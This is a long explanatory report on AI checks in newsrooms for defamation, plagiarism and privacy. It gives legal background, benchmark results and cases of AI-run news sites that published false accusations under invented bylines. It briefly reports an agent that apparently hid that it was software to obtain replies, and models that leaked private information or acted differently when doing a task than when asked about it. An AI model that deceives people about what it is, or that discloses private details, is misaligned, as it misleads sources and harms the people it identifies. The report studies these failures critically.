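A pipeline can catch some omissions by listing the important facts in the source documents and checking whether the draft includes them. Shomrim, an Israeli news organisation, has built a prototype of a related tool that looks for more than 30 patterns of weak reporting before or after publication, according to JournalismAI's *Shomrim’s AI tool flags subtle news distortions*. But comparing the draft with its source documents can't reveal that the regulator's later decision is missing if the pipeline never received that decision.

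Some facts aren't in any document. If a mechanic says a manager told him in the depot yard to skip inspections, only the people who were there know whether it happened.

### Can an agent make the phone call?

Agents can now send emails and make phone calls, so a pipeline could try to ask the mechanic, the manager and the company. The agent Winnie got no interviews, but "Michael Chen" at Acutus, apparently software that hid what it was, got replies. An agent that disclosed it was software would probably do worse with a worried employee, who has to decide whether to trust the caller, than with a company that wants to answer an accusation.

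A conversation doesn't prove who is speaking, even when a human reporter makes the call. *The Telegraph* withdrew an interview with a man who said he was struggling to pay school fees. Press Gazette reports that he was a rich banker who had deceived the reporter about his identity.

Editors are now adding identity checks. *The age of impersonators and AI* (Looi, 2026) reports that *Science* has started to require a video call with every journalist. Looi and his colleagues plan to contact writers through a second channel besides email. Other editors he met discussed asking people to touch their face and show the back of their monitor, to rule out an AI video filter. *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that expert networks, which connect paying clients with specialists, have added identity checks and questions designed to expose AI avatars.

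An agent could take over some of this work. To confirm the mechanic's job, it could find the depot's number independently, call the switchboard and ask whether he works there. But that call might reveal to Harrow that the mechanic is talking to the press. A reporter would recognise the danger and might ask for a payslip or meet him in person instead. A careful publisher could program the agent to avoid the depot and request documents, but the agent would then also have to check that the documents were genuine and belonged to the person sending them.

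Even if the agent confirms the mechanic's identity, it still has to establish whether he saw what he describes. It could ask him which coaches were in the yard that day and check his answer against the maintenance log, then put the allegation to the manager. If the manager denies it and no one else was there, a better fact-checking model won't settle the matter, and the publisher has to decide whether the mechanic's word is enough to print the accusation.

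## Can a model spot defamation before publication?

A model can pick out the sentences in a draft that accuse an identifiable person of something that could harm their reputation, which is where a media lawyer would start. Whether a publisher can safely print those sentences depends largely on evidence outside the draft. No public test appears to compare a model's judgement with a media lawyer's.

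### What the lawyer asks

A lawyer first considers what an ordinary reader would understand by the words, because a libel claim depends on that meaning, not on what the writer intended. English courts settle on a single "natural and ordinary meaning". They distinguish between a story that presents someone as guilty and one that presents reasonable grounds for suspicion, and a publisher who relies on truth as a defence must prove whichever meaning the court chooses. Even a short phrase can need its own hearing. 5RB's *Meaning ruling in Andy Ngo v Guardian News & Media Ltd* describes a 2025 trial over the meaning of "alt-right agitator" in an album review.

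The lawyer then works out who readers could identify. A story can defame someone without naming them if some readers can tell who it is about.

For each damaging claim, the lawyer also asks what the publisher could prove in court. An anonymous source who won't testify may convince an editor but be of little use at trial.

A publisher that can't prove an allegation may still have a defence. Privilege protects some reports, such as a fair and accurate account of a court case, even if the allegation is false. A public-interest defence can protect careful reporting on an important subject, so a court may examine how the journalists worked. In one Australian case, a surgeon complained of 75 defamatory meanings in a *60 Minutes* investigation and related articles. The court dismissed his claim only after a trial of more than 50 days, according to Banco Chambers' *Public interest and contextual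 truth defences upheld in Federal Court defamation proceedings* (2025).

Finally, the lawyer checks whether the reporter asked the subject for comment. The subject's reply may show that the story is wrong, and a genuine attempt to get a reply helps a public-interest defence.

The answers also depend on the country. In the United States, the person suing must prove that a factual claim about them was false and defamatory, that it reached someone else and caused harm, and that the publisher was at fault, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*. Public officials and public figures must also prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. English law is harder on publishers, who have to prove that a statement was true. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) describes English libel as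 a matter of strict liability, so an honest mistake is not in itself a defence. The person suing must still show serious harm to their reputation. They also have only one year to start a claim, compared with two in Florida, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025). A model that applied American rules to a story published in London could easily approve a statement that exposes the publisher to a libel claim.

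### One accusation, five questions

Suppose the Harrow Coaches draft contains this sentence: "A former mechanic says the company's operations director signed brake certificates for coaches that nobody had inspected."

| Question | From the text | From documents or enquiries | A decision about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it mean? | The director probably faked safety records | The headline and photo that will appear with it | Whether to prepare to prove guilt or only suspicion |
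| Who is identifiable? | Someone with a specific job at a named company | Who held the job at the time | Whether to describe the person more vaguely |
| Can the newspaper prove it? | The only stated evidence is one man's word | The certificates, the maintenance log, the mechanic's willingness to testify | Whether a court would believe him |
| Is there a defence? | The subject is children's safety | Any court or regulator's findings, and the reporter's notes | Whether the reporting was careful enough |
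| Did the director get to comment? | The draft contains no reply | The reporter's emails and call records | Whether he had enough time |

A current model could probably fill in the second column quite well. A publisher could give it many of the documents it needs for the third column, but someone would still have to ask the mechanic whether he would testify.

The answer in the last column can't be looked up. Suppose the lawyer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the director will sue and that defending the case would cost £300,000. The expected cost is £30,000, but the 10 percent is a guess, and a small newspaper might not survive paying the full £300,000. It might still publish because children travel on the coaches. A model can suggest a probability and calculate the expected cost, but the publisher has to choose how much risk to accept.

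Rewording can move the risk to someone else. If the newspaper replaces "operations director" with "a manager" and Harrow has only three managers, readers who know the company may suspect all of them, including two who did nothing.

### Accurate quotation is usually no defence

Suppose a newspaper has a recording of a mechanic accusing a director of signing false certificates. A sentence reporting the accusation would pass both a source check and a quotation check. But English law generally treats a publisher that repeats an allegation as if it had made the allegation itself. To rely on truth as a defence, the newspaper would have to prove that the director signed false certificates, and the recording proves only that the mechanic accused him. American law starts from a similar rule, but it protects publishers more because the plaintiff must show fault.

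Adding "allegedly" doesn't fix a defamatory accusation. If a pipeline sends a flagged accusation back to the writer model, the model could easily return the same accusation with "allegedly" added, and a reviewer that looks mainly at tone might then approve it.

An established newsroom can also get into trouble by repeating others' allegations. In October 2026 the BBC apologised to the two men who run the news site Pink News after airing allegations involving sexual misconduct (Tobitt, 2026, *BBC apologises to Pink News bosses over defamatory sexual misconduct claims*).

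Privilege is the main exception for court stories, but it has conditions. *Fair and accurate reporting of court proceedings* (Cochrane, 2026) describes an article in *The Independent* about a New York lawsuit that accused the filmmaker Beau Kerouac of fraud. The newspaper published it in February 2025, three days after the claimants filed the suit. The claimants dropped the suit in June, and in July Kerouac asked the newspaper to remove or update the article.

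*The Independent* added a note that the case "was dismissed" at an early stage and that the court had made no finding for either side. Cochrane argues that the note was inaccurate because it left out that the claimants had withdrawn the case themselves, and so suggested that the allegations might have some truth to them. The newspaper at first insisted that privilege protected its report. Kerouac sued, and in October 2026 the newspaper apologised, removed the article and agreed to pay damages and his legal costs.

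Cochrane was Kerouac's solicitor. The parties settled, so no court ruled on whether privilege applied. The case is still awkward for automated review. A model might well have found that the original article matched the New York claim, and it would have found a dismissal in both the note and the court record. The omission is obvious only to a reviewer who asks what a reader would conclude about Kerouac.

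The original article also became riskier after publication, when no pre-publication check could help. Software could be useful here because it can check court records daily for every case a site has covered, which few newsrooms have the staff to do. It would still need a rule for what to do when a case ends.

### A district attorney accused of murder

In 2024 Hoodline, a network of local American news sites that uses AI, published a headline saying that the San Mateo County district attorney had been charged with murder, when in fact the district attorney's office had charged someone else. Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA* traces the mistake to a post on X from the office's account. The post began with the accused man's name, and the software had apparently joined the account's name, "San Mateo County District Attorney", to it.

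A search for the name of the district attorney, Stephen Wagstaffe, would have exposed the error. The article itself also contained a clue, because it said his own office had helped to arrest him. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who came across the story in Google News, at first wondered whether the office had passed the case to another prosecutor to avoid a conflict of interest.

A model asked to flag criminal accusations against identifiable people would almost certainly have flagged this article. But it would also have flagged a correct version, since that too would have accused a named man of murder. A publisher that covers crime will get such flags routinely, so each one has to trigger a check that the story names the right person. A second model checking the story against the same run-together text the writer received could make the same mistake, so the pipeline should store the account's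 name separately from the post.

Hoodline promised readers a "human touch" and editorial oversight. After Techdirt's article, the site added a note blaming a "typo", according to Futurism's *AI-Powered News Site Accidentally Accuses District Attorney of Murder* (2024). Hoodline's story carried the byline of a reporter the site had invented.

### A photograph of the wrong broadcaster

In October 2023 BNN Breaking, a site based in Hong Kong, published a story about a "prominent Irish broadcaster" facing trial over alleged sexual misconduct. The text didn't name the accused, but the photo at the top showed Dave Fanning, an Irish DJ and talk-show host. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reports that the trial had nothing to do with Fanning and that the court later acquitted the broadcaster who was on trial.

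BNN had used a chatbot to paraphrase another site's article, which left the defendant unnamed because of a court order. The software then presumably chose a picture to fit the phrase "prominent Irish broadcaster", according to The New York Times' *The life, death and rebirth of an AI-generated news outlet* (2024). MSN, Microsoft's news portal, promoted the story, which stayed for hours on the default homepage of anyone in Ireland using Microsoft's browser.

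BNN's staff were supposed to check the AI's output for errors, but the tool eventually produced hundreds or even thousands of stories a day. The founder then told one employee to focus on widely read stories, such as those MSN republished. But a false accusation has already done much of its damage by the time many people have read it.

A legal reviewer that read only the text could reasonably have concluded that the BNN story identified no one. The reviewer needs to see everything the reader will see, including the headline, the photo and its caption. A simple blocking rule would also have worked here. The article contained a statement that the broadcaster's identity was "withheld due to legal restrictions", so the pipeline should have refused to publish it with a photo of any recognisable person.

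Fanning began a defamation case against BNN and Microsoft. In January 2024 the Irish High Court allowed him to serve it on BNN and asked for more information about Microsoft's American parent company. No outcome appears to have been reported.

A conventional newspaper can make a similar mistake. The *Daily Mail* ran a photo of the businessman Dale Vince next to a headline about someone else, a "'sex pest' donor". Tobitt (2026) reports in *Dale Vince wins damages on appeal over 'unfair' Daily Mail headline juxtaposition* that Vince won damages on appeal after three years. He won under data protection law, so a reviewer looking only for libel might have missed the legal risk even after noticing the photo.

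### How well do models classify defamation?

In the most direct test, Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026) asked models whether each of 3,263 German social media posts could be a crime under Germany's laws on insult and defamation (*MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*). The posts came from a right-wing extremist network, and the official labels marked about 13 percent of them as criminally relevant.

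The false alarm rates in the table are calculated from the catch rates, the precision and the number of posts in each category. Gnadt and colleagues report the catch rates and precision, and *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) gives the number of posts.

| Set-up | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, given only the numbers and titles of the laws | 100% | about 61% |
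| GPT-5.5, given six legal steps and examples | 75% | about 15% |
| Gemma-4 26B, given the six steps and examples | 74% | about 13% |
| Gemma-4 E4B, a small model trained on labelled posts | 43% | about 3% |
| A program that copies the label of the most similar post | 36% | about 8% |

With the shortest instructions, GPT-5.5 caught every criminal post but flagged about two-thirds of the whole collection. With detailed instructions, it raised far fewer false alarms but missed a quarter of the criminal posts. The wording of a prompt can therefore determine whether a model flags too much or misses real cases, which matters for a site like RuntimeWire, whose agents use legal risk to decide which stories a person reads first.

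Even 15 percent is a high false alarm rate for a newsroom. If the same rates applied to 1,000 news drafts, including ten that were legally dangerous, GPT-5.5 would catch seven or eight of the dangerous drafts and flag about 150 of the others. Gnadt and colleagues recommend using such models to sort posts for human review, not to make decisions on their own.

Steigerwald and colleagues had nine trained models vote on each post and scored 83 on the same task, compared with 74 for Gnadt's best entry. The score balances missed cases against false alarms for both categories. Their largest model scored 13 points higher with training than with prompting alone. A publisher with years of drafts marked up by its lawyers might be able to train a model the same way, if it could use those confidential documents.

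These results may understate what current models can do, because Gnadt and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning and allowed only a true-or-false answer. When they gave one Gemma model the legal steps separately and without examples, it often returned a request for more information instead of a decision on whether a post was about an identifiable person. It gave no usable answer in 648 cases, mostly because the posts contained words such as "they" without enough context. The researchers counted these as failures to answer, but a careful lawyer might also have requested more context.

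The larger problem is that the test mostly covers insults, while news publishers worry mostly about factual claims. The third of the labelling scheme's six steps asks whether a post makes a factual claim or expresses an opinion. If it makes a factual claim, the researchers' instructions treat it as not criminal, because a court would need outside evidence to decide whether the claim was true. A post accusing the Harrow director of faking certificates would therefore count as not criminal, while one calling him a disgusting rat might count as criminal.

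### Meaning and missed issues

Some research bears on the lawyer's individual questions. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested whether models can tell how an ordinary person would understand a legal text, and found that slight changes in the question's format could produce very different answers. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a model that gave an unqualified yes when asked whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping, but gave the opposite answer with other prompts.

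An English court, like the model, will eventually choose one meaning, but nobody knows which before publication, so the lawyer has to prepare for the worst plausible one. A pipeline could ask for several readings of the Harrow sentence, in differently worded prompts, and treat the most damaging reasonable one as the meaning the newspaper must be able to defend. That would catch more risks and probably raise more false alarms.

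Models have done fairly well at spotting legal issues outside defamation. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) cites an earlier study in which some AI tools, including ChatGPT 4, did better than junior lawyers at finding issues in contracts. Its own test used a customer's complaint against an Indian hotel, and people rated the answers from models and a lawyer with modest experience. *LexIssue* (2026) tests newer models on identifying the disputed issues in Chinese civil cases.

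These tasks give the model a description of the dispute or, in contract review, the whole contract. A media lawyer often has to notice what is missing from a story, such as the director's reply or the final result of a court case. High scores on contracts are therefore a reason to expect some skill with the text of a news story, but weak evidence about the rest of a media lawyer's job.

### Invented and misused case law

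A model may support its legal advice with a case that doesn't exist. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models gave invented or false answers to between 58 and 88 percent of questions about American federal cases. Those models are now very old, but prominent law firms were still filing court documents with AI errors in April 2026. Tools that search a legal database make fewer such mistakes but still make some, according to *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026).

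A real case must also support the advice and apply in the relevant country at the relevant date. A genuine American ruling on public figures, for example, could be useless to a newspaper sued in London.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models detect when a legal citation doesn't support the claim attached to it. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 60 percent of the bad citations in a set of court opinions and 82 percent in a set of lawyers' briefs, with false alarm rates of 13 and 14 percent. When told to check the cited page more closely, models caught more bad citations but also rejected more sound ones.

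In 92 percent of the harder missed errors that included a word-for-word quotation, the quoted words did not appear on the cited page. An ordinary text search would have caught these without any legal reasoning.

### Tools that publishers have tried

CaliberAI, an Irish company, makes software that looks for potentially libellous sentences. Its models look for claims that a person or group did something illegal, immoral or otherwise taboo, as *Double Check for Defamation* explains. Mediahuis, *The Guardian*, the *Financial Times* and *The New York Times* took part in an early trial, according to Silicon Republic. (Mediahuis's more recent trial of AI agents also includes one for legal review.)

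CaliberAI makes a plausible case that publishers need help. It told Silicon Republic that members of the Irish newspaper group NewsBrands spent more than €30 million defending defamation cases between 2010 and 2015. The company sells a remedy, so it has an interest in making the problem look large, but Irish libel cases are notoriously expensive.

A tool like this mostly covers the second column of the Harrow table. It can alert an editor to the accusation against the director, and an editor in a hurry may well need that, but it can't determine from the sentence whether the certificates were false.

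A law-school clinic has built a different kind of tool that answers legal questions from journalists and artists. Its developers gave it sample questions with correct answers and research memos the clinic had written since 2017. Columbia Journalism Review describes a second program that checks whether the cases in each answer exist, contain the quoted words and concern the right subject. It shows green if the cases pass and yellow if there may be a problem. But the program checks only the legal research, not the news story. If a reporter asks about a photo of Fanning and describes him as the man on trial, every case in the answer could be real and relevant, and the photo would still be defamatory.

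No independent catch or false alarm rates for either tool appear to be public.

### How to compare a model with a media lawyer

A useful test would start with about 200 unpublished news drafts, each with the planned headline and photo, the reporter's notes, any recordings and the messages sent to the subject. Experienced lawyers would plant serious legal faults in 60 of them. One draft might describe an unnamed person precisely enough to identify them, another might report a lawsuit that the claimant has since withdrawn, and a third might depend on a source who refuses to testify. Many of the 140 sound drafts should contain harsh accusations that the publisher can defend, so that a model can't score well by flagging every accusation.

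The model and a group of media lawyers who hadn't seen the drafts would then review the same material under the same country's law. Both should be able to ask the reporter questions. If the lawyers ask whether the mechanic will testify and the model doesn't, the test should record that.

The researchers would need to measure several things:

- the catch rate for each of the five questions, since a model might be excellent at identification and poor at defences
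- the false alarm rate on the sound drafts
- how often a suggested change removes the legal risk without removing a true and important claim
- how much the results improve when reviewers get the documents as well as the text

The test would need at least 60 faults to be informative. If a reviewer catches 48 of 60, its measured catch rate is 80 percent, but its true rate could be about ten points higher or lower because of chance.

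Correct answers for a defamation test are harder to establish than for a test of factual errors. To test whether a model judges the meaning of a statement correctly, researchers could use published court rulings, such as the one on "alt-right agitator", as long as the model's training ended before the ruling. Otherwise the model might remember the result. Lawsuits are a poor way to score the model's other judgments, because many people who could sue never do, and a legally risky story may cause no trouble for years.

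For decisions about risk, a separate panel of lawyers could say whether they would publish each draft. They will sometimes disagree, and the researchers should report how often. If two experienced lawyers would make opposite decisions about the Harrow story, a model whose decision matches one of theirs hasn't made an error, and the publisher still has to decide.

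## Can software catch plagiarism and privacy breaches?

Software can usually recognise copied text when it has the original to compare, but it has more trouble when it must find the original itself. Privacy breaches are harder still to catch, because comparing texts doesn't reveal them. They depend on who the story is about, how the publisher got the information and what readers already know.

### Matching words

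On 6 January 2026 the *New York Times* published Alex Preston's review of the novel *Watching Over Her*. In late March a reader told the newspaper that the review resembled one published in the *Guardian* the previous August, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*. Preston, a freelancer, said he had used an AI tool on his own draft and had not noticed the language it "dropped in", Tobitt reports. The Decoder's *The New York Times drops freelancer* says the tool had gone online and taken passages from the *Guardian*. The *Times* stopped working with Preston but found no problems in his earlier reviews.

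The simplest plagiarism check looks for the same words in the same order. It ignores punctuation, cuts both texts into overlapping runs of, say, five words, and flags any run that appears in both. FlowingData's *Writer uses AI in New York Times book review* (2026) quotes some of the matching passages. The *Guardian* called the novel "a song of love to a country of contradictions", and the *Times* called it "a love song to a country of contradictions". The last five words match, so the program would flag them. It would miss "lazy Machiavellian Stefano", which also appears in both reviews but is only three words long. A program set to three words would catch that phrase, but it would also flag unrelated stories that share a common phrase such as "the prime minister".

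Word matching could therefore have caught this case, as long as the program had the *Guardian* review to compare against. It would have missed a more thorough rewrite, since changing every fifth word is enough to avoid any five-word match.

### Matching meaning

To catch a paraphrase, software can compare meaning instead of wording. A language model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software flags pairs whose lists are closer than a set limit.

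PAN, a series of public competitions in text analysis, has tested word-matching and meaning-matching programs on AI paraphrases. Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, paired scientific papers on similar subjects and had language models paraphrase paragraphs from one paper into the other. Each program got both papers and had to find the borrowed paragraphs. An older word-matching program found 5 to 8 percent of the borrowed text, depending on how the researchers averaged the results, while the best meaning-matching program found 82 to 83 percent.

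However, only 45 to 58 percent of what the meaning-matching program flagged was plagiarized. Papers on the same subject resemble each other even without copying, and so do two reporters' stories about the same council meeting. About 70 percent of the test pairs contained plagiarism, so a publisher whose drafts are mostly original should expect an even larger share of false alarms.

Exact matches can be much more reliable than matches in meaning. On an older PAN collection, 99 percent of the text that the word-matching program flagged was copied, compared with 71 percent for the best meaning-matching program from the 2025 test. A publisher could reasonably block a draft for a long exact match, but treat a match in meaning only as a reason to compare the texts more closely.

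An editor who reads only the rewritten text is unlikely to do better. Wahle reports in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) that people trying to spot paraphrases by GPT-3, a 2020 model, were right 53 percent of the time, barely above chance.

### Finding the original

A plagiarism checker usually has to find the source that a draft copied. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which language models merged two to four scientific papers into a new one, and entrants had to find the originals among 100,000 papers. The best entry searched sentence by sentence, using both words and meaning.

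In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) tested whether software can recognise a copied idea. They had GPT-4o disguise the content of 480 research papers as new proposals, then asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to detect the copying.

| Task | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find paraphrased passages, with the original supplied | Matching word sequences | 5–8% of the copied text found |
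| | Matching meaning | 82–83% found |
| Find the originals among 100,000 papers | Ranking by shared uncommon words | 58% of originals in the top ten |
| | Best competition entry | 85% in the top ten |
| Recognise a disguised research idea | Model with the original supplied | 89% caught |
| | Model that had to search for it | 51–69% caught |
| | Turnitin, a commercial checker | 0 of 36 caught |

Ranking papers by uncommon words did surprisingly well because it ignores word order, and technical terms often remain after paraphrasing. Names and figures might serve the same purpose in news. But the ranking produces a top ten even for an honest draft, so a separate step is needed to determine whether any of those papers was copied. The organisers had also selected AI-written papers that kept recoverable traces of their sources. On a second set without that selection, the best entry they could test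 put 80 percent of the originals in its top ten, although that test did not include the overall winner.

Gupta and Pruthi's models are old, and the test contained only copied proposals, so it gives no false alarm rate. The gap between 89 percent and 51 to 69 percent still suggests that the search is the weak point. News publishers face the same difficulty when the original is behind a paywall, appeared only in print, or went online too recently to be in the search index.

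An automated pipeline has an advantage over an editor here, because it can save every page the writer model opens. Comparing the finished draft with those pages is easier than searching for an unknown source. If Preston's tool had kept such a record, the *Guardian* review would have been in it. The record can't include text that the model reproduces from its training data, so the pipeline should still search the web.

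Some matches are legitimate, such as agency copy the publisher has paid for or a credited quotation from a press conference. The software should check for credit and permission before it blocks a story.

### Copying the reporting

A site can also take another outlet's reporting without copying its wording. The South Florida Standard published three stories a day under the names of invented journalists, including an editor-in-chief called Sofia Delgado. According to WLRN's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (2026), much of the content appears to have come from Florida Politics, which covers state government. The Standard's operator, Drew Chapin, who runs an online reputation company, said he had set up 17 such sites with more than 3,500 pages. The Standard went offline after reporters from The Florida Trib started asking questions.

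The site's administrators said they hadn't intended to plagiarise. But if a pipeline's main job is to rewrite other outlets' stories without credit, a plagiarism check at the end would have to block most of what it produces. In August 2023, *Plagiarism-Bot?* (Brewster, Wang and Palmer, 2023) had already identified 37 sites that used chatbots to rewrite stories this way.

Nota, a company that makes AI writing tools, told Poynter that its local news sites were supposed to use public information, not other outlets' work. But one of its editors ran local outlets' stories through the tools and published the results under his own byline. Poynter found more than 70 examples, with material from at least 29 outlets and 53 journalists, according to Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* (2026). Nota took down all eleven sites after journalists contacted it.

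Restricting what goes into the pipeline could have prevented this. If the software accepts only council papers, court records and other approved documents, an editor can't feed it a rival's article. The publisher would then miss stories that other newspapers broke. To cover those, the publisher could have the software trace each fact to its source and require a credit and a link when a fact comes from only one outlet. A publisher with this rule that reported the 11 overdue Harrow buses would have to credit the newspaper that got the maintenance log.

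Copied structure is harder to trace. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 AI-written research documents. The experts found that 12 had borrowed heavily from earlier work, and the original authors confirmed it. In one case, a "weighted adjacency matrix" had become a "resonance graph", but the method was the same step by step. Earlier reviewers had assessed that proposal's novelty and feasibility without noticing the copying. A news rewrite can likewise keep another reporter's choice of examples and order of argument while replacing every sentence. Asking a model to compare the two stories' outlines might reveal this, but the publisher still has to decide how much similarity to accept.

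### Why the same detail can be allowed or forbidden

Editors checking for privacy problems look for children's names, victims of sexual offences, facts covered by a court order, health details and home addresses. None of these is always wrong to publish. A newspaper can name a child who wins a chess tournament, usually with a parent's consent. British court reports often give a defendant's street so that readers don't confuse him with someone else, but in a sexual offence case this could identify a victim who lives at the same address.

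In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, victims of sexual offences have lifelong anonymity from the moment they make an allegation, even if a court acquits the accused. Victims aged 16 or over can waive this in writing, according to *Sexual offences*, guidance from IPSO, a British press regulator. The *Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 1992* forbids publishing anything about a victim that is likely to lead the public to identify them, so a publisher can't comply just by removing a fixed list of details. In October 2026 a woman received a three-month jail sentence for breaching victims' anonymity, and she is on bail pending an appeal (Savage, 2026, *Woman jailed for three months for breaching anonymity of Donaldson victims*).

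A program that checked only the law would have passed two stories described in the Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *Victims of sexual assault*, but IPSO allowed only one of them. *The Argus*, in Brighton, named a woman who said she was a victim of sexual assault. IPSO allowed this because she was on trial for assault and wasting police time, and her anonymity did not extend to those separate proceedings. The *Daily Record*, in Scotland, named a man after a court acquitted the woman he had accused. Scottish law gave him no automatic anonymity, but IPSO ruled that the newspaper had broken the industry's code because it had no adequate reason to name him.

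### How personal-data detectors work

The simplest detectors of personal information look for patterns, such as the digits of a phone number or the @ in an email address. Others use a small trained model that labels each word as part of a name, part of an address, or not sensitive. A large language model can instead read the whole document and follow written instructions about what to remove.

*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compares 35 models on 200 documents, including emails, medical records and legal papers. It marks some items as always sensitive and others as dependent on context. A model's score is roughly the number of always-sensitive items it removes, divided by the total number of those items plus penalties for bad removals. For example, a model that removes eight out of ten and wrongly blanks out two harmless passages scores about 8 / 12, or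 0.67.

The best large models averaged 0.71, and the best small detectors 0.58. On the documents that 85 people also worked on, the best models scored 0.81 and the people's majority decisions scored 0.77. The people removed 89 percent of the always-sensitive items but only 48 percent of the items whose sensitivity depended on context. Some people removed nearly all of the context-dependent items, while others removed hardly any.

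This is encouraging for a publisher that wants to keep phone numbers and passwords out of its stories. It is much weaker evidence about news judgement, because the score depends little on whether a model removes the context-dependent items. News stories also name people on purpose, so a detector that flagged every name would flag nearly every story.

### Can models judge the context?

Much of the research on privacy and language models uses the theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of its setting. Whether it fits depends on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

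The Harrow driver, for example, can properly tell a doctor about their depression, and the doctor can tell a specialist. If the newspaper tells its readers, the fact is the same but the recipient and the terms have changed. The terms would be different again if the driver had agreed to an interview about working with depression.

PrivacyLens, a 2024 test, puts models in 493 scenarios of this kind. *IDP-Bench* (2026) summarises the results: leading models leaked private information in more than 25 percent of interactions, and models often behaved differently when carrying out a task than when answering questions about it. A reviewer model that can explain why a diagnosis is private may therefore still include it when told to produce a finished story. Asking for a separate privacy verdict before any rewriting seems safer.

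Those models are old, but newer ones still have the problem. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) cites a test of workplace agents that use retrieved documents, in which neither larger models nor deeper reasoning solved it. The same paper reports that training models to reason about contextual integrity reduces improper disclosures, but *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless-looking training for other purposes can damage a model's privacy judgement. A publisher that trains a model on its house style should therefore retest how the model handles private information.

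In news, unlike in these tests, the recipient is always the public, so the model doesn't have to work out who should see what. But the public interest can sometimes justify publishing what a person wants to hide, such as a pilot's failing eyesight. None of these tests appears to measure how well models judge when it does.

### A court report that names no victim

Suppose a pipeline writes this report about an invented case:

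"Gareth Pole, 54, sexually assaulted a member of staff at his village bakery, a court heard. The assaults took place on Saturday mornings between March and June 2024. The victim, who was 19, left that September to train as a nurse."

The report doesn't name her, and none of its sentences identifies her alone. But anyone who knew the bakery could combine the details.

| Detail | Bakery staff who still fit |
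|---|---|
| Worked there between March and June 2024 | 12 |
| Worked on Saturday mornings | 5 |
| Was 19 | 2 |
| Left in September to train as a nurse | 1 |

Editors call this jigsaw identification. A personal-data detector would probably flag Pole's name and age, and perhaps the dates. If the pipeline deleted everything flagged, it could remove the defendant's name, which the newspaper is normally free to publish, and leave in the nursing course. Splitting the report into single claims, which works well for checking facts, would hide the problem altogether. Brynjólfsson and colleagues leave this kind of identification to future versions of their test.

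A language model that reads the whole report could do better. The pipeline could have it list every detail about the victim and assess whether a colleague or neighbour could work out who she is. Without information that the bakery had only 12 staff, the model would have to treat the workforce as small. The test has to consider people who know her because identification by them counts too. When the *Greenock Telegraph* published the dates and addresses of several assaults, IPSO rejected its defence that an "average reader" could not have identified the victims.

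Human editors miss these combinations too. The *Gazette* in Paisley reported a child victim's age when the offences began, the months over which they took place, and the day of the week connected with how the defendant met the child. IPSO ruled that these details together were likely to help identify the child.

Removing her age, the Saturdays and the nursing course would leave 12 possible victims. That may still be too few, so the newspaper might also leave out that she worked for Pole. But if a rival has already reported that the victim worked at the bakery, a reader could combine the two stories. The pipeline therefore has to search for earlier coverage, including the newspaper's own. It also has to check links, because a link crediting the rival could lead readers to the missing detail.

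Pictures need the same check. A photo of the bakery's staff could identify someone despite all the cuts to the text. A program that checks only text would miss the photo, as it would have missed Surrey Speak's AI-generated picture of a murder victim.

A simpler rule, narrower than Redazione Zero's ban, is to stop every automated story that mentions a sexual offence or a child in a court case. Recognising the subject is much easier than judging whether someone could identify the victim. A publisher that wants to cover these cases can have a trained person read the stories, and a small local site may have only a few a month. Caution matters more here than with plagiarism because a publisher can add a missing credit later, but neighbours who have identified a victim will still know after the story is corrected.

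The rule also has to cover enquiries an agent makes before publication. A *Daily Mail* reporter looking for interviews visited a friend of two victims and the homes of victims' parents, and his questions revealed that the people he named were probably victims. IPSO upheld a complaint even though the newspaper had published no story. An agent that emailed all 12 bakery workers to check whether the report was safe could do the same harm.

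## Who is answerable when no person has reviewed the text?

A publisher can be liable for a story that nobody read before publication, but liability is easier to establish in some countries than in others. In the United States, a person suing for defamation generally has to prove that the publisher was at fault, which is difficult when no one at the company knew what the story said. German courts can order a company to stop spreading a false statement without finding anyone at fault. The main rulings so far concern chatbots, search engines and a business-information site, so applying them to automated news involves some guesswork.

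### Whose state of mind counts?

American defamation law has two main levels of fault. A private person who sues usually has to prove at least negligence, which means that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have taken. Public officials and public figures have to prove, with clear and convincing evidence, that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Courts call this "actual malice", though it has little to do with spite.

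Suppose an automated American site reports that a state senator took a bribe, when she actually testified against the man who did. No one read the story before it was published. To win a defamation suit, the senator has to prove that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, not just the company as a whole, as the Delaware judge Adams (2026) explains in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

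The Supreme Court created the actual malice standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed a political advertisement containing errors it could have found by checking its own archive. The Court held that the articles in the newspaper's files didn't prove that the responsible staff knew the advertisement was false, and that failing to check them was negligent at most.

The senator would have a similar problem. The pipeline may have given the model the court record of her testimony, but no employee had read it. The programmers had never heard of her. The owner knew that the software sometimes made mistakes but did not know about this one.

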